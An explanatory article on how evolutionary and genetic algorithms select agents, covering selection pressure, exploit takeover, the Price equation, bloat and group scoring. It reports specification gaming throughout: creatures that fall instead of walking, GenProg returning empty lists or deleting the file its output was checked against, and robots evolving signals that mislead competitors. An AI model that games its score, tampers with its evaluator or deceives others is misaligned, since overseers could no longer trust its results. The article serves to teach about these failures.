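# Specifying Fitness Objectives for Agents Produced by Evolutionary and Genetic Algorithms

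## How evolutionary algorithms produce agents

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies some of them with random changes, copying the better candidates more often. A candidate can be anything a computer can store, such as the shape of a wing, a timetable or a trading rule. If the candidates are agents, meaning programs or robot controllers that take in information about their surroundings and act on them, the algorithm can produce behaviour that nobody wrote by hand. That behaviour depends on which candidates the algorithm copies.

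Evolution does not require living matter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness (some variants leaving more descendants than others). A computer can supply all three by copying data structures in memory (replication), editing the copies at random (variation), and using a rule to choose which structures to copy (differential fitness).

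Several computer scientists independently had the idea of evolutionary algorithms in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996). The best known is John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Holland wanted a general theory of how populations adapt, in both nature and machines. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the later engineering uses as "just icing on the cake" for him.

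### Writing a candidate down

Before the algorithm can run, someone has to decide how to encode a candidate. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes a whole route. The string is the genotype, meaning the inherited encoding. The route the robot drives is the phenotype, meaning the body, program or behaviour that results from the encoding.

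The algorithm alters the genotype, a string of bits that encodes the robot's moves, by cutting and joining strings and flipping bits. It then scores the phenotype, which is the journey the robot makes. A small change to the genotype can cause a large change in the phenotype. For example, if flipping a single bit near the start changes "forward" to "right", the robot makes every later move from a different spot.

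### The loop, step by step

The designer usually fills the initial population at random, so that the first candidates spread as evenly as possible over what the encoding can express. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) reports that most populations have tens or hundreds of candidates. Nearly all of these first candidates are bad. For example, a random route for the robot mostly goes back and forth near the entrance.

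The next step is evaluation, which scores each candidate using a rule called the fitness function. Mitchell's rule for the robot is to let it drive the route and then count the steps that remain between its final position and the exit, with fewer steps meaning a higher score. Getting that number takes a simulator, or a real robot in a real room. The fitness function and whatever tests, simulator, hardware or judge it relies on together make up the evaluator. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, a short survey of the field, estimate that evaluation accounts for 99% of the computation in most real-world problems. They add that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. If the designer leaves a requirement out of the score, candidates will meet it only by luck.

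The algorithm then picks parents, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to be picked. It can pick the same candidate several times, and in most versions even a weak candidate has some chance. The designer decides how steeply the probability rises with the score, and this decision has large effects.

Crossover combines two parents. In the simplest form, the algorithm cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails. For example, cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100. The algorithm does this to some fraction of the pairs, typically a majority, and copies the rest unchanged.

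Mutation makes small random changes to the offspring. On bit strings it flips each bit with a low probability, and Mitchell gives 0.001 as a typical value. Researchers argued for a long time about whether crossover or mutation mattered more. Holland thought crossover essential and treated mutation as a kind of insurance, while some of his contemporaries used no crossover and a few later claimed that it did harm. Eiben and Schoenauer report general agreement that the answer depends on the problem. Crossover helps if there is a meaningful way to mix two solutions, and otherwise mutation alone may be enough.

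Replacement, the last step, varies more in practice than textbook summaries suggest. In Mitchell's simple version, the offspring replace the entire old population, so the best candidate found so far can disappear between one generation and the next. *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 magazine article by Holland, describes a version in which the offspring replace only low-scoring strings and the parents remain in the population.

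One pass through evaluation, selection, crossover, mutation and replacement is a generation. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 or more generations. Because chance affects nearly every step, two runs of the same program usually differ in their details. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and describe averaging over more than 15 independent runs as normal practice.

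### One generation by hand

Mitchell's textbook illustrates one generation with a toy problem. The starting population is four strings of eight bits. A string's score is the number of ones in it, so the best possible string, 11111111, scores 8. The starting population's average score is 3.

| String | Genotype | Score | Expected number of times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
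| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

Under this selection rule, the expected number of times a string is picked equals its score divided by the population's average score. The rule works like a roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its score, so B's slice covers half the wheel. Four spins select two pairs of parents. Suppose the spins select B and D, then B and C. String A then has no offspring, purely by chance, although it scored twice as much as C.

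B and D cross over after the first bit. One child takes B's first bit and D's remaining seven, giving 10110100. The other takes D's first bit and B's remaining seven, giving 01101110. The second pair, B and C, does not cross over (the crossover probability in the example is 0.7), so its children are copies of B and C. Mutation then changes the sixth bit of the first child and the first bit of the copy of B from 1 to 0.

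| Child | Origin | Genotype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | B and D, then a mutation | 10110000 | 3 |
| F | B and D | 01101110 | 5 |
| C | copy of C | 00100000 | 1 |
| B′ | copy of B, then a mutation | 01101110 | 5 |

The average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the population has lost its best string, which scored 6. Both mutations lowered fitness, and without them the average would have been 4. Mutations are also far more frequent here than the stated rate implies. At a rate of 0.001 per bit, a population of 32 bits should have about one mutation every 31 generations. The example includes two so that the reader can see how mutation works.

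The algorithm still needs mutation. All four strings in the starting population have a 0 in the eighth position, and crossover only rearranges bits that the parents already have. Without mutation, no string could get a 1 there, and the search would stop at 7 at best. Two of the four new strings are also identical, which shows how quickly a small population can lose variety. Holland wrote that mutation provides "insurance" against this danger, since selection has nothing to choose between in a uniform population.

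### Programs and networks

Bit strings are a poor way to store programs. Holland points out that mating or mutating the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, would usually yield no program at all, since one misplaced symbol can stop it running. Genetic programming avoids this by storing each program as a tree. The tree for the formula (x + 2) × y, for example, has the multiplication at the top and two branches below it, one for y and one for the smaller tree x + 2. Crossover swaps branches between two parents, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. If these operators preserve the grammar, the child is a valid program, though it may be useless, and it can be longer or shorter than either parent. The algorithm scores the child by running it, for instance on sample inputs with known answers, and the rest of the loop stays the same. John Koza set out the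 method in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, some thirty years after Holland began.

Evolution strategies came from engineering. Ingo Rechenberg introduced them in Germany in the 1960s to tune the measurements of devices such as airfoils, and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them further. The genotype is a list of real numbers. To mutate it, the algorithm adds to each number *x* a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero:

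x′ = x + σ · N(0, 1)

Here N(0, 1) is a draw from the standard bell curve and σ sets the typical size of the step, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Rechenberg's first version had one parent and one mutated offspring, with no crossover. Later versions let μ parents produce λ offspring and then choose the next μ parents by score, either from parents and offspring together (the "plus" strategy) or from the offspring alone (the "comma" strategy). Selection therefore happens at the replacement step. Many versions also store σ in the genotype, so the step size mutates and evolves with everything else.

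Neuroevolution is the use of an evolutionary algorithm to produce neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In the simplest case, the genotype is the list of weights and the phenotype is the working network, which might take in a robot's joint angles and output commands to its motors. Either a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy can evolve the weights, and in 1995 Mitchell listed network weights among the things researchers had already evolved with genetic algorithms. Some versions of neuroevolution also evolve how the units are connected.

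Gradient descent, the more usual way to train a network, calculates for each weight the direction of change that would most improve the result. This requires a measure of success that varies smoothly with the weights. Vié and colleagues note that an evolutionary algorithm does not require this. It needs only a score for each candidate at the end of the test, which is useful when the only available measure is how far a robot travelled.

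### Selection with a score and without one

In every case so far, someone has written a score. Lehman and colleagues compare this with horse breeding, where the breeder chooses which animals to mate, perhaps the fastest or the smallest, to serve a human goal. A fitness function automates that choice. This is called explicit fitness, and most engineering work uses it. The comparison slightly overstates what a fitness function can do, because a breeder who wants speed can still reject a fast horse that bites, whereas the function applies only the criteria someone wrote into it.

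The other mode, implicit fitness, corresponds to natural selection. Digital organisms live in a simulated world and compete for limited resources, such as artificial nutrients, the processor time they need to copy themselves, or storage space for their genomes. Some last long enough to reproduce and others disappear, but no one scores them or sets a target. Researchers mostly use implicit fitness to study evolution itself, which is much closer to Holland's original purpose than designing airfoils is. The designer still has plenty of influence, but exerts it indirectly by writing the rules of the world.

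In both modes, selection ultimately acts on reproductive success, the number of offspring a candidate leaves. With explicit fitness, the algorithm first computes a score, which determines how many offspring a candidate can expect. With implicit fitness, there is no such score. Mitchell explains that biologists usually use an organism's fitness to mean its chance of living to reproduce or some function of how many offspring it has. This kind of fitness changes with the population, since an organism that thrives among slow competitors may die out among fast ones. An explicit score can be independent of the population, as when it counts the ones in a bit string.

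### The designer's goal, the score and the agent's own goal

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants a legged robot to walk with a stable gait and scores each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. The engineer's goal also includes much that they may never have put into words, such as not wrecking the motors. The fitness function is the distance traveled, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It is a sensible proxy because a robot that walks well will usually walk far.

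A controller can score well for distance travelled without producing a gait. One that throws the robot into a single long forward dive could have the best score in an early generation, when most other controllers make the robot topple over on the spot. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the objective as written while failing the designer's goal. Lehman and colleagues liken such results to stories in which a genie grants a wish exactly as worded.

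The agent's own goal is whatever its internal reward or decision process directs it toward while it runs. The fitness score need not play any part in that process, because the algorithm can calculate it after the trial and use it only to decide which controllers to copy. Many evolved controllers are just fixed sets of reflexes that map joint angles to motor commands, and it is doubtful whether controllers this simple have a goal in any useful sense.

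Suppose a walking robot's controller can learn during its trial, and has inherited an internal signal that strengthens whatever movement has just made the lamp at the far end of the test track look bigger. On the track, the robot gets closer to the lamp by walking farther, so the controller scores well and leaves many copies. In a room with the lamp a metre away, the same robot will walk one metre, perhaps with an excellent gait, and stop. The engineer wanted steady walking, the fitness function measured distance, and the robot pursues the lamp. Scores from the track cannot distinguish this robot from one whose internal signal responds to distance walked, because both walk equally far there.

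## How selection acts on a score

Apart from luck, only a candidate's score affects its chance of becoming a parent, so selection does not favor a robot that walks for the sake of walking over one with the same score that follows the lamp. The selection operator, the rule that chooses parents based on their scores, determines how many offspring a candidate with a good score can expect. Selection pressure is how strongly a better score raises that expected number.

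### Three selection operators

Fitness-proportional selection, the roulette wheel in Mitchell's example, gives a candidate that scores f an expected f/f̄ picks, where f̄ is the population's average score. The selection pressure therefore depends on how the designer scaled the scores. If the fitness function gave every string in the example 100 extra points, string B would score 106 against an average of 103, and its expected picks would fall from 2 to 1.03. The strings and their order would be the same, but selection would barely favor the better ones. Something similar happens late in many runs, when most candidates have high scores that differ only slightly.

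*Hitting times of local and global optima in genetic algorithms* (2016) notes that this operator has no setting for selection pressure. A designer can add one by raising every score to a power. Squaring the four original scores increases B's expected picks from 2 to about 2.9.

Truncation selection ranks the population by score, keeps a fixed fraction from the top and gives each survivor the same chance of becoming a parent. A candidate that barely makes the cut is therefore as likely to be picked as the best one. If the algorithm keeps the best 20%, each survivor is picked five times on average, and the rest are never picked. Keeping a smaller fraction increases the selection pressure.

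Tournament selection chooses each parent by drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best. Larger tournaments increase the selection pressure. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 100 points to all of them changes nothing. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournament selection as the standard operator in evolutionary computation because it is simple and fast.

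The table compares the operators in a population of 1,000 from which the algorithm picks 1,000 parents.

| Operator | What sets the pressure | Expected picks, best candidate | Expected picks, median candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | The scores themselves | Its score ÷ the average | Its score ÷ the average |
| Truncation, best 20% | Fraction kept | 5 | 0 |
| Tournament of two | Tournament size | About 2 | About 1 |
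| Tournament of seven | Tournament size | About 7 | About 0.1 |

### How fast an exploit spreads

Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 outscores all the others through an exploit, a way of scoring well that the designer did not intend. The algorithm selects parents in tournaments of seven and uses no crossover or mutation, so every offspring is an exact copy of its parent. The algorithm can draw the same candidate more than once for a tournament.

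A tournament produces a parent without the exploit only if all seven entrants lack it. If a fraction q of the population lacks it now, the fraction that lacks it after the next round will be q⁷ on average. The starting value of q is 0.999, so the share with the exploit after t rounds is

1 − 0.999^(7^t)

The share of candidates with the exploit is about 0.7% after the first round, 4.8% after the second, 29% after the third, 91% after the fourth and over 99.99% after the fifth. These figures ignore luck, but the exploit is unlikely to disappear by chance. The probability that it does so in the first round, when only one candidate has it, is about one in 1,100. A designer who inspected 20 random candidates would expect to find the exploit in one of them after the second round and in 18 after the fourth. By Mitchell's figures, a typical run goes on for at least another 45 generations.

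David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb used this kind of calculation in 1991 to compare selection operators. Their measure was takeover time, the number of generations the best candidate needs to fill the population when selection is the only thing operating. For tournaments of size k in a population of N, the formula above implies that fewer than one candidate without the exploit remains once k^t exceeds N ln N, so the takeover time is roughly

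t ≈ ln(N ln N) / ln k

For 1,000 candidates, this gives a takeover time of 4.5 rounds with tournaments of seven and 12.8 with tournaments of two. For a million candidates, takeover with tournaments of seven still needs only 8.4 rounds. A bigger population therefore does little to delay takeover, since takeover time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

Fitness-proportional selection usually spreads an exploit more slowly than tournament selection does. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), which applies genetic algorithms to string theory, says the typical takeover time grows with N log N. Unlike in a tournament, the speed also depends on how much higher the exploit scores. If it scores 10% more than everything else, it needs about 73 rounds to reach half of a population of 1,000. If it scores ten times as much, it needs three, which is faster than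 in tournaments of seven. An exploit that makes the score extremely large, perhaps through a bug in the simulator, is therefore especially dangerous under fitness-proportional selection.

In real runs, crossover and mutation break some copies of the exploit, and better candidates may appear before the takeover is complete. Designers who expect a problem to have many mediocre solutions often choose weaker selection pressure to keep the population varied for longer, although this slows the search.

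### The Price equation

After a takeover, the whole population has the winner's other features too. If the candidate with the exploit happened to drag one leg, every robot now drags one leg. An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes how selection changes any trait, including traits that nobody scored:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, such as height, and w is the number of offspring a candidate leaves. A bar means the population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The last term accounts for imperfect inheritance. In it, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents, weighted by their number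 of offspring.

The proof starts from the next generation's average trait, which is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄ because each parent contributes w offspring whose average trait is z + Δz. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz), and the first two terms are the covariance of w and z.

Five creatures have heights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and leave 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 offspring respectively. Their average height is 3, and their average number of offspring, w̄, is 1. If offspring inherit height exactly, the new heights are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, with an average of 4.4. The average of w times z is (3 + 4 + 15)/5 = 4.4, so the covariance is 4.4 − 3 = 1.4. The inheritance term is zero, so the equation also gives a new average of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4. If every offspring were instead half a unit shorter than its parent, the inheritance term would be −0.5 and the average would rise only to 3.9.

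The fitness function in this example may have scored speed rather than height, and perhaps the tall creatures were fast because they toppled over, as Karl Sims's simulated creatures did. Selection favours any heritable trait that covaries with the score. The calculation is the same whether the trait produces the high score or merely occurs in the same genotypes, but in the second case crossover can separate the trait from the high score over time.

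*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment in which small round robots evolved to drive through a maze without collisions. The robots could drive equally well in either direction, and the fitness function did not specify one. However, they had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. The best robots in every replicate drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that led with the other side hit more corners.

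A population can lose a useful ability that no longer affects the score. In another of their experiments, robot predators evolved to chase robot prey. Once the predators were catching nearly all the prey before reaching a wall, they lost the ability to avoid walls. The covariance between wall avoidance and offspring had become very small, so mutations that damaged the ability could accumulate. A behaviour that a designer wants but leaves out of the score can therefore disappear even after it has evolved.

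The Price equation also explains why roulette-wheel selection weakens over a run. Under fitness-proportional selection, each candidate has f/f̄ offspring on average. If the trait is the score itself and copying is exact, the expected gain in average score is therefore the variance of the scores divided by their average. Mitchell's four strings have a variance of 3.5 and an average of 3, so the expected gain is about 1.17, slightly more than the gain of 1 from the actual spins in the example. As scores rise and bunch together, their average goes up and their variance falls, and both changes reduce the expected gain.

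The equation is an identity that holds whatever the reason for the covariance, and a designer cannot use it to predict which traits will covary with the score. The covariance also depends on the population and the test. A track with a low ceiling might well have favoured short creatures.

### Bloat

In genetic programming, program size often behaves like height in the example. The program trees grow over many generations, frequently with little or no improvement in their scores. Much of the added code does nothing, such as a branch that multiplies a result by one or an instruction behind a condition that is never true. Researchers call this growth bloat.

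The Price equation narrows down the cause. When crossover swaps branches between two trees, one child gains exactly the nodes that the other loses. If the algorithm keeps both children, crossover by itself leaves the average size unchanged, and, mutation aside, the inheritance term is zero. Larger trees must therefore be leaving more offspring than smaller ones. There are several competing explanations for why they do:

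- **Protection.** Most crossovers damage a program that works. If half of a tree is inert, about half of the cuts fall where they do no harm, and the child keeps its parent's score. Programs with more padding thus have more successful descendants.
- **Removal bias.** A harmless swap has to remove a branch that lies wholly inside inert code, and such branches tend to be small. The branch that replaces it can be any size. Children that keep their parent's score are therefore larger than the parent on average.
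- **Crossover bias.** Repeated swapping creates many tiny trees and a few very large ones. Tiny trees are usually too simple to solve the problem, so selection removes them and the average size of the remaining parents goes up.
- **The number of long programs.** There are far more long programs than short ones that behave in any given way. A search that keeps finding equally good programs will mostly find longer ones.

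All of these explanations predict that trees will grow, so observing growth does not distinguish between them. More than one could be at work in the same run.

The simplest remedy for bloat is to penalise size in the score. *EvolvingBehavior* (Partlan, Soto and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that evolves behaviour trees, the branching sets of rules that control many video-game characters. The designer gives each measure of success a weight, and the tool adds up the weighted measures. The designer can also include a penalty for the number of nodes in the tree. Partlan and colleagues expect most games to need this penalty, because a bloated tree is hard for a person to read and edit.

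A size penalty lowers a program's score as the program grows. If the score is performance minus 0.01 per node, a branch of 30 nodes raises the score only if it adds more than 0.3 to performance. Trees still bloat if the penalty is too small. If it is too large, the best-scoring program may be a tiny one that does almost nothing, which is a new way to score well without meeting the goal. A gentler method uses size only to break ties. Pareto selection keeps size and performance as separate scores, and lexicase selection keeps the result on each test case separate.

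### Scoring individuals or groups

When agents live together, the behaviour of one can change the scores of the others, so the designer has to decide whether to score each agent or the whole group. Poultry breeders faced this choice before roboticists did. Laying hens that share a cage may peck out each other's feathers, and some kill and eat their cage-mates.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, set out why breeding from the best individual hens can backfire. A hen's genes have a direct effect on her own record, A_D, and a social effect on the record of each cage-mate, A_S. In a cage of n hens, her genes' total effect is

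A_D + (n − 1)A_S

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 eggs to her own total but reduce each of her 11 cage-mates' totals by 2. Her record looks excellent, so a breeder who scores individual hens will select her. But the cage lays 12 fewer eggs, so a breeder who scores cages is more likely to reject her.

For unrelated cage-mates, the response to individual selection has the same sign as Var(A_D) + (n − 1)Cov(A_D, A_S). If hens with good records tend to harm others, the covariance is negative, and the second term can outweigh the first if the cage holds enough hens. Selection for more eggs then reduces egg production. As in the Price equation, selecting on a score also changes traits correlated with it, in this case harm to cage-mates.

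William Muir tested group scoring on White Leghorn hens in an experiment that began in 1982 (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He housed the daughters of each father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

That is a very large improvement in four generations. But Muir compared the selected line with an unselected line in single-bird cages, so his experiment does not show what would have happened if he had scored the same hens one by one. There is evidence from other animals that individual scoring can backfire. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which selecting individual flour beetles for larger populations made the next generation's population smaller. In another, selecting individual quail for body weight in unrelated groups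 of 16 led to a slight decline in weight.

Breeders could also score the harmful behaviour directly. In one experiment, selecting against bouts of feather pecking reduced pecking significantly within three generations. Ellen and colleagues consider this method impractical for commercial breeding because someone has to watch the birds. It also misses inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked.

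#### Robots that push tokens

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) separated two choices that Muir's design combined: whether group members are related, and whether selection acts on individuals or groups. The researchers simulated teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. Some teams were clones and others were unrelated robots. For both kinds of team, they tried scoring individuals and scoring teams, with 20 runs of 300 generations for each combination.

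A robot could push a small token alone, earning one point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. When the arena held both kinds, unrelated robots scored individually collected most of the small tokens but few of the large ones, which were harder to move and earned each pusher no more than a small token did. Teams of clones mainly collected large tokens and had higher team scores.

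A follow-up experiment shows how much depends on who gets the points. For 300 generations, unrelated robots under individual scoring received five points each when two of them delivered a large token, and they evolved to collect mostly large tokens. When the same ten points were then split equally among all ten team members, cooperation soon collapsed. By generation 500 the teams were collecting mostly small tokens, and the average robot's score had fallen. Selection had favoured robots that outscored their rivals, even though this left nearly everyone worse off.

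Scoring unrelated robots as teams did not solve the problem. The robots did go for the large tokens, but a team's score was weak evidence about any one member because it also depended on the other members. Unrelated robots scored this way performed poorly in all three of the study's tasks. With clones, a team's score is evidence about a single genotype, and scoring teams instead of individual robots made no significant difference. The results apply to tasks in which all the robots do the same job, since the study did not test tasks that reward specialisation.

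Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, then varied how closely the robots in a group were related. The rule, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, predicts that costly help will spread if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipients and r is their genetic relatedness to the helper. Each robot that delivered a food item could keep the reward or share it among the other seven robots in its group. The researchers tested 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half of their items, as the random robots of the first generation had.

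#### Robots that signal

The same research group found that the choice of what to score could also determine whether robots helped or misled each other. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for each twentieth at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself change a robot's score, but at most eight robots could feed at once, so attracting others to the food could lower the robot's own score.

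The researchers used truncation selection, keeping either the best 20% of robots or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. They again tested clones and unrelated robots, and ran 20 lines for 500 generations in each of the four combinations.

When the robots were clones and were scored as a colony, they evolved useful signals in every line. In 12 lines, robots lit up near the food and others approached the light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in all but one of those lines the others avoided the light. Lines that signalled food performed better, averaging about 260 against 197 for those that signalled poison. But none of the lines that had settled on signalling poison switched during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have confused the colony, so any switch would have lowered the score before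 it could raise it.

Useful signals also evolved when only one of the two conditions held, both in clones scored individually and in unrelated robots scored as a colony. Unrelated robots scored individually evolved to light up far from the food. Other robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 lines, so the signal drew competitors away. The fitness function rewarded time at the food, and a robot could get more of it by misleading its competitors. Colonies of these robots performed worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

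The paper suggests that the robots' attraction to blue light came first. Early robots flashed at random, and since they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Approaching the light was therefore a good way to find food, which later made it worthwhile to flash away from the food.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed up on this competition in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. The robots quickly evolved to hide the food's location, but they never completely stopped revealing it. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, some 60% of robots never lit up near food, while about 10% did so most of the time. As the light became a less reliable guide to food, robots benefited less from suppressing it. The covariance between suppression and number of offspring shrank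 until mutation could produce robots that lit up near food as fast as selection removed them.

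## When the score measures the wrong thing

The fitness function in the signalling experiments at least measured feeding directly. Designers more often have to score a proxy, which can look reliable in an early population but fail once selection begins.

Suppose an engineer wants creatures that crawl and scores them by speed. The first population has 1,000 creatures, of which 990 are short and get all their speed from crawling. The other ten are tall and cannot crawl, but they topple over faster than any short one can crawl. If the engineer watches 20 creatures chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them is tall, in which case speed will look like a perfect measure of crawling. Truncation selection that keeps the fastest 20% will keep all ten tall creatures, and after three rounds of selection and exact copying there will be no crawlers left.

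*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this problem with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, a candidate that scores m has an expected goal value of m × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With equal variances, the expected goal value is half the score, so a high-scoring candidate is still likely to be better than average. The outcome is worse if very large discrepancies are more common than very large goal values. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between M and G becomes negative among the top scores. Exploits plausibly produce discrepancies of this kind, since a fall or a software bug can add far more to a score than any real improvement.

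### Poor measures, missing requirements and accidental patterns

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to move across land, and Lehman and colleagues report that he scored each creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring, so that it could no longer turn its initial height into speed.

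Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the maximum height of its centre of gravity. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall, motionless tower. He then scored the greatest distance from the ground reached by whichever block had started lowest, which made standing still useless. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up into the air. Lehman and colleagues report no fix for the second score. Measuring the lowest point of the whole body at each moment would probably have ruled out both exploits.

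GenProg, which uses genetic programming to fix faulty programs, had similar trouble with its tests. Its fitness function is based on how many test cases a modified program passes. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, described a trial on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in sorted order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg's fix always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Weimer reports that more tests gave a better repair.

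In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a file of correct output. One candidate deleted the file and output nothing, and the comparison gave it a perfect score. The rest of the population also got perfect scores because they were scored against the same file. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers dealt with such cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours. This exploit worked by damaging the evaluator, like the simulator and hardware exploits in the next section.

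A reasonable measure can omit something that experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system, scoring designs on optical performance within a written specification. The winning design was twice as good as two families of designs that earlier work had found to be probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the specification did not forbid. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a fix, though a limit on thickness would be an obvious one.

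William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like a buckyball (a hollow cage of carbon). The score was the energy the physicists' model assigned to an arrangement, and lower was better. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists had checked their model carefully, but it did not exclude this case. After they patched the model, the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

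The third cause is an accidental pattern in the test data. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted neural networks that could learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Their networks received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that a network would have to learn during its lifetime. To their surprise, the best networks had almost no connections and used few of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its last reward. Randomising the order solved the problem. The measure itself was fine, because a network that had really learned would have eaten the same objects.

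Distinguishing these causes is useful because they need different repairs: a better measure, an added constraint or different test data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler distinction between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints. It calls the boundary fuzzy, and the carbon case could fall on either side.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, also distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, where an agent achieves the goal but does damage that the score ignores, such as a robot that knocks over a vase on the way to its destination. Another of Weimer's stories is harder to classify. GenProg had five tests for a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. It closed the hole by removing POST altogether. After a sixth test was added, it found a good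 repair.

### Why exploits turn up first

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the designer wanted. A creature that falls needs only the right body, while one that walks also needs limbs that move in the right order. The networks that alternated only had to track their last reward. Learning which objects were poisonous would have required them to recognise each object and connect it with the result of eating it.

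Simple behaviours usually require fewer changes to the genotype. Suppose an exploit is one particular bit flip away from the current population, while the intended behaviour needs three particular flips that are harmful unless they all occur together. At Mitchell's typical mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, with 1,000 offspring per generation, the exploit will appear about once every generation and the intended behaviour about once in a million generations. Many different genotypes may also produce the same exploit; for example, many different tall bodies can fall over.

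Once the exploit has spread, the intended behaviour has to outscore it. A clumsy walker might have done well in a population that could barely move, but among creatures that fall quickly it will leave few offspring and may never get the chance to improve.

GenProg's search had little to guide it past the exploits to a correct repair. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that for most of the defects in GenProg's main benchmark, the faulty program already passed every test but one. A half-finished repair therefore scored no better than no repair, and the genetic search could easily become random. Deleting the code that the failing test exercised, by contrast, often took only one edit.

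A search may also find only exploits because it can't reach anything better. Another repair system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the benchmark's 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) partly attributes the poor results of earlier repair systems to the scarcity of correct patches.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

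The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the two that are easiest to confuse.

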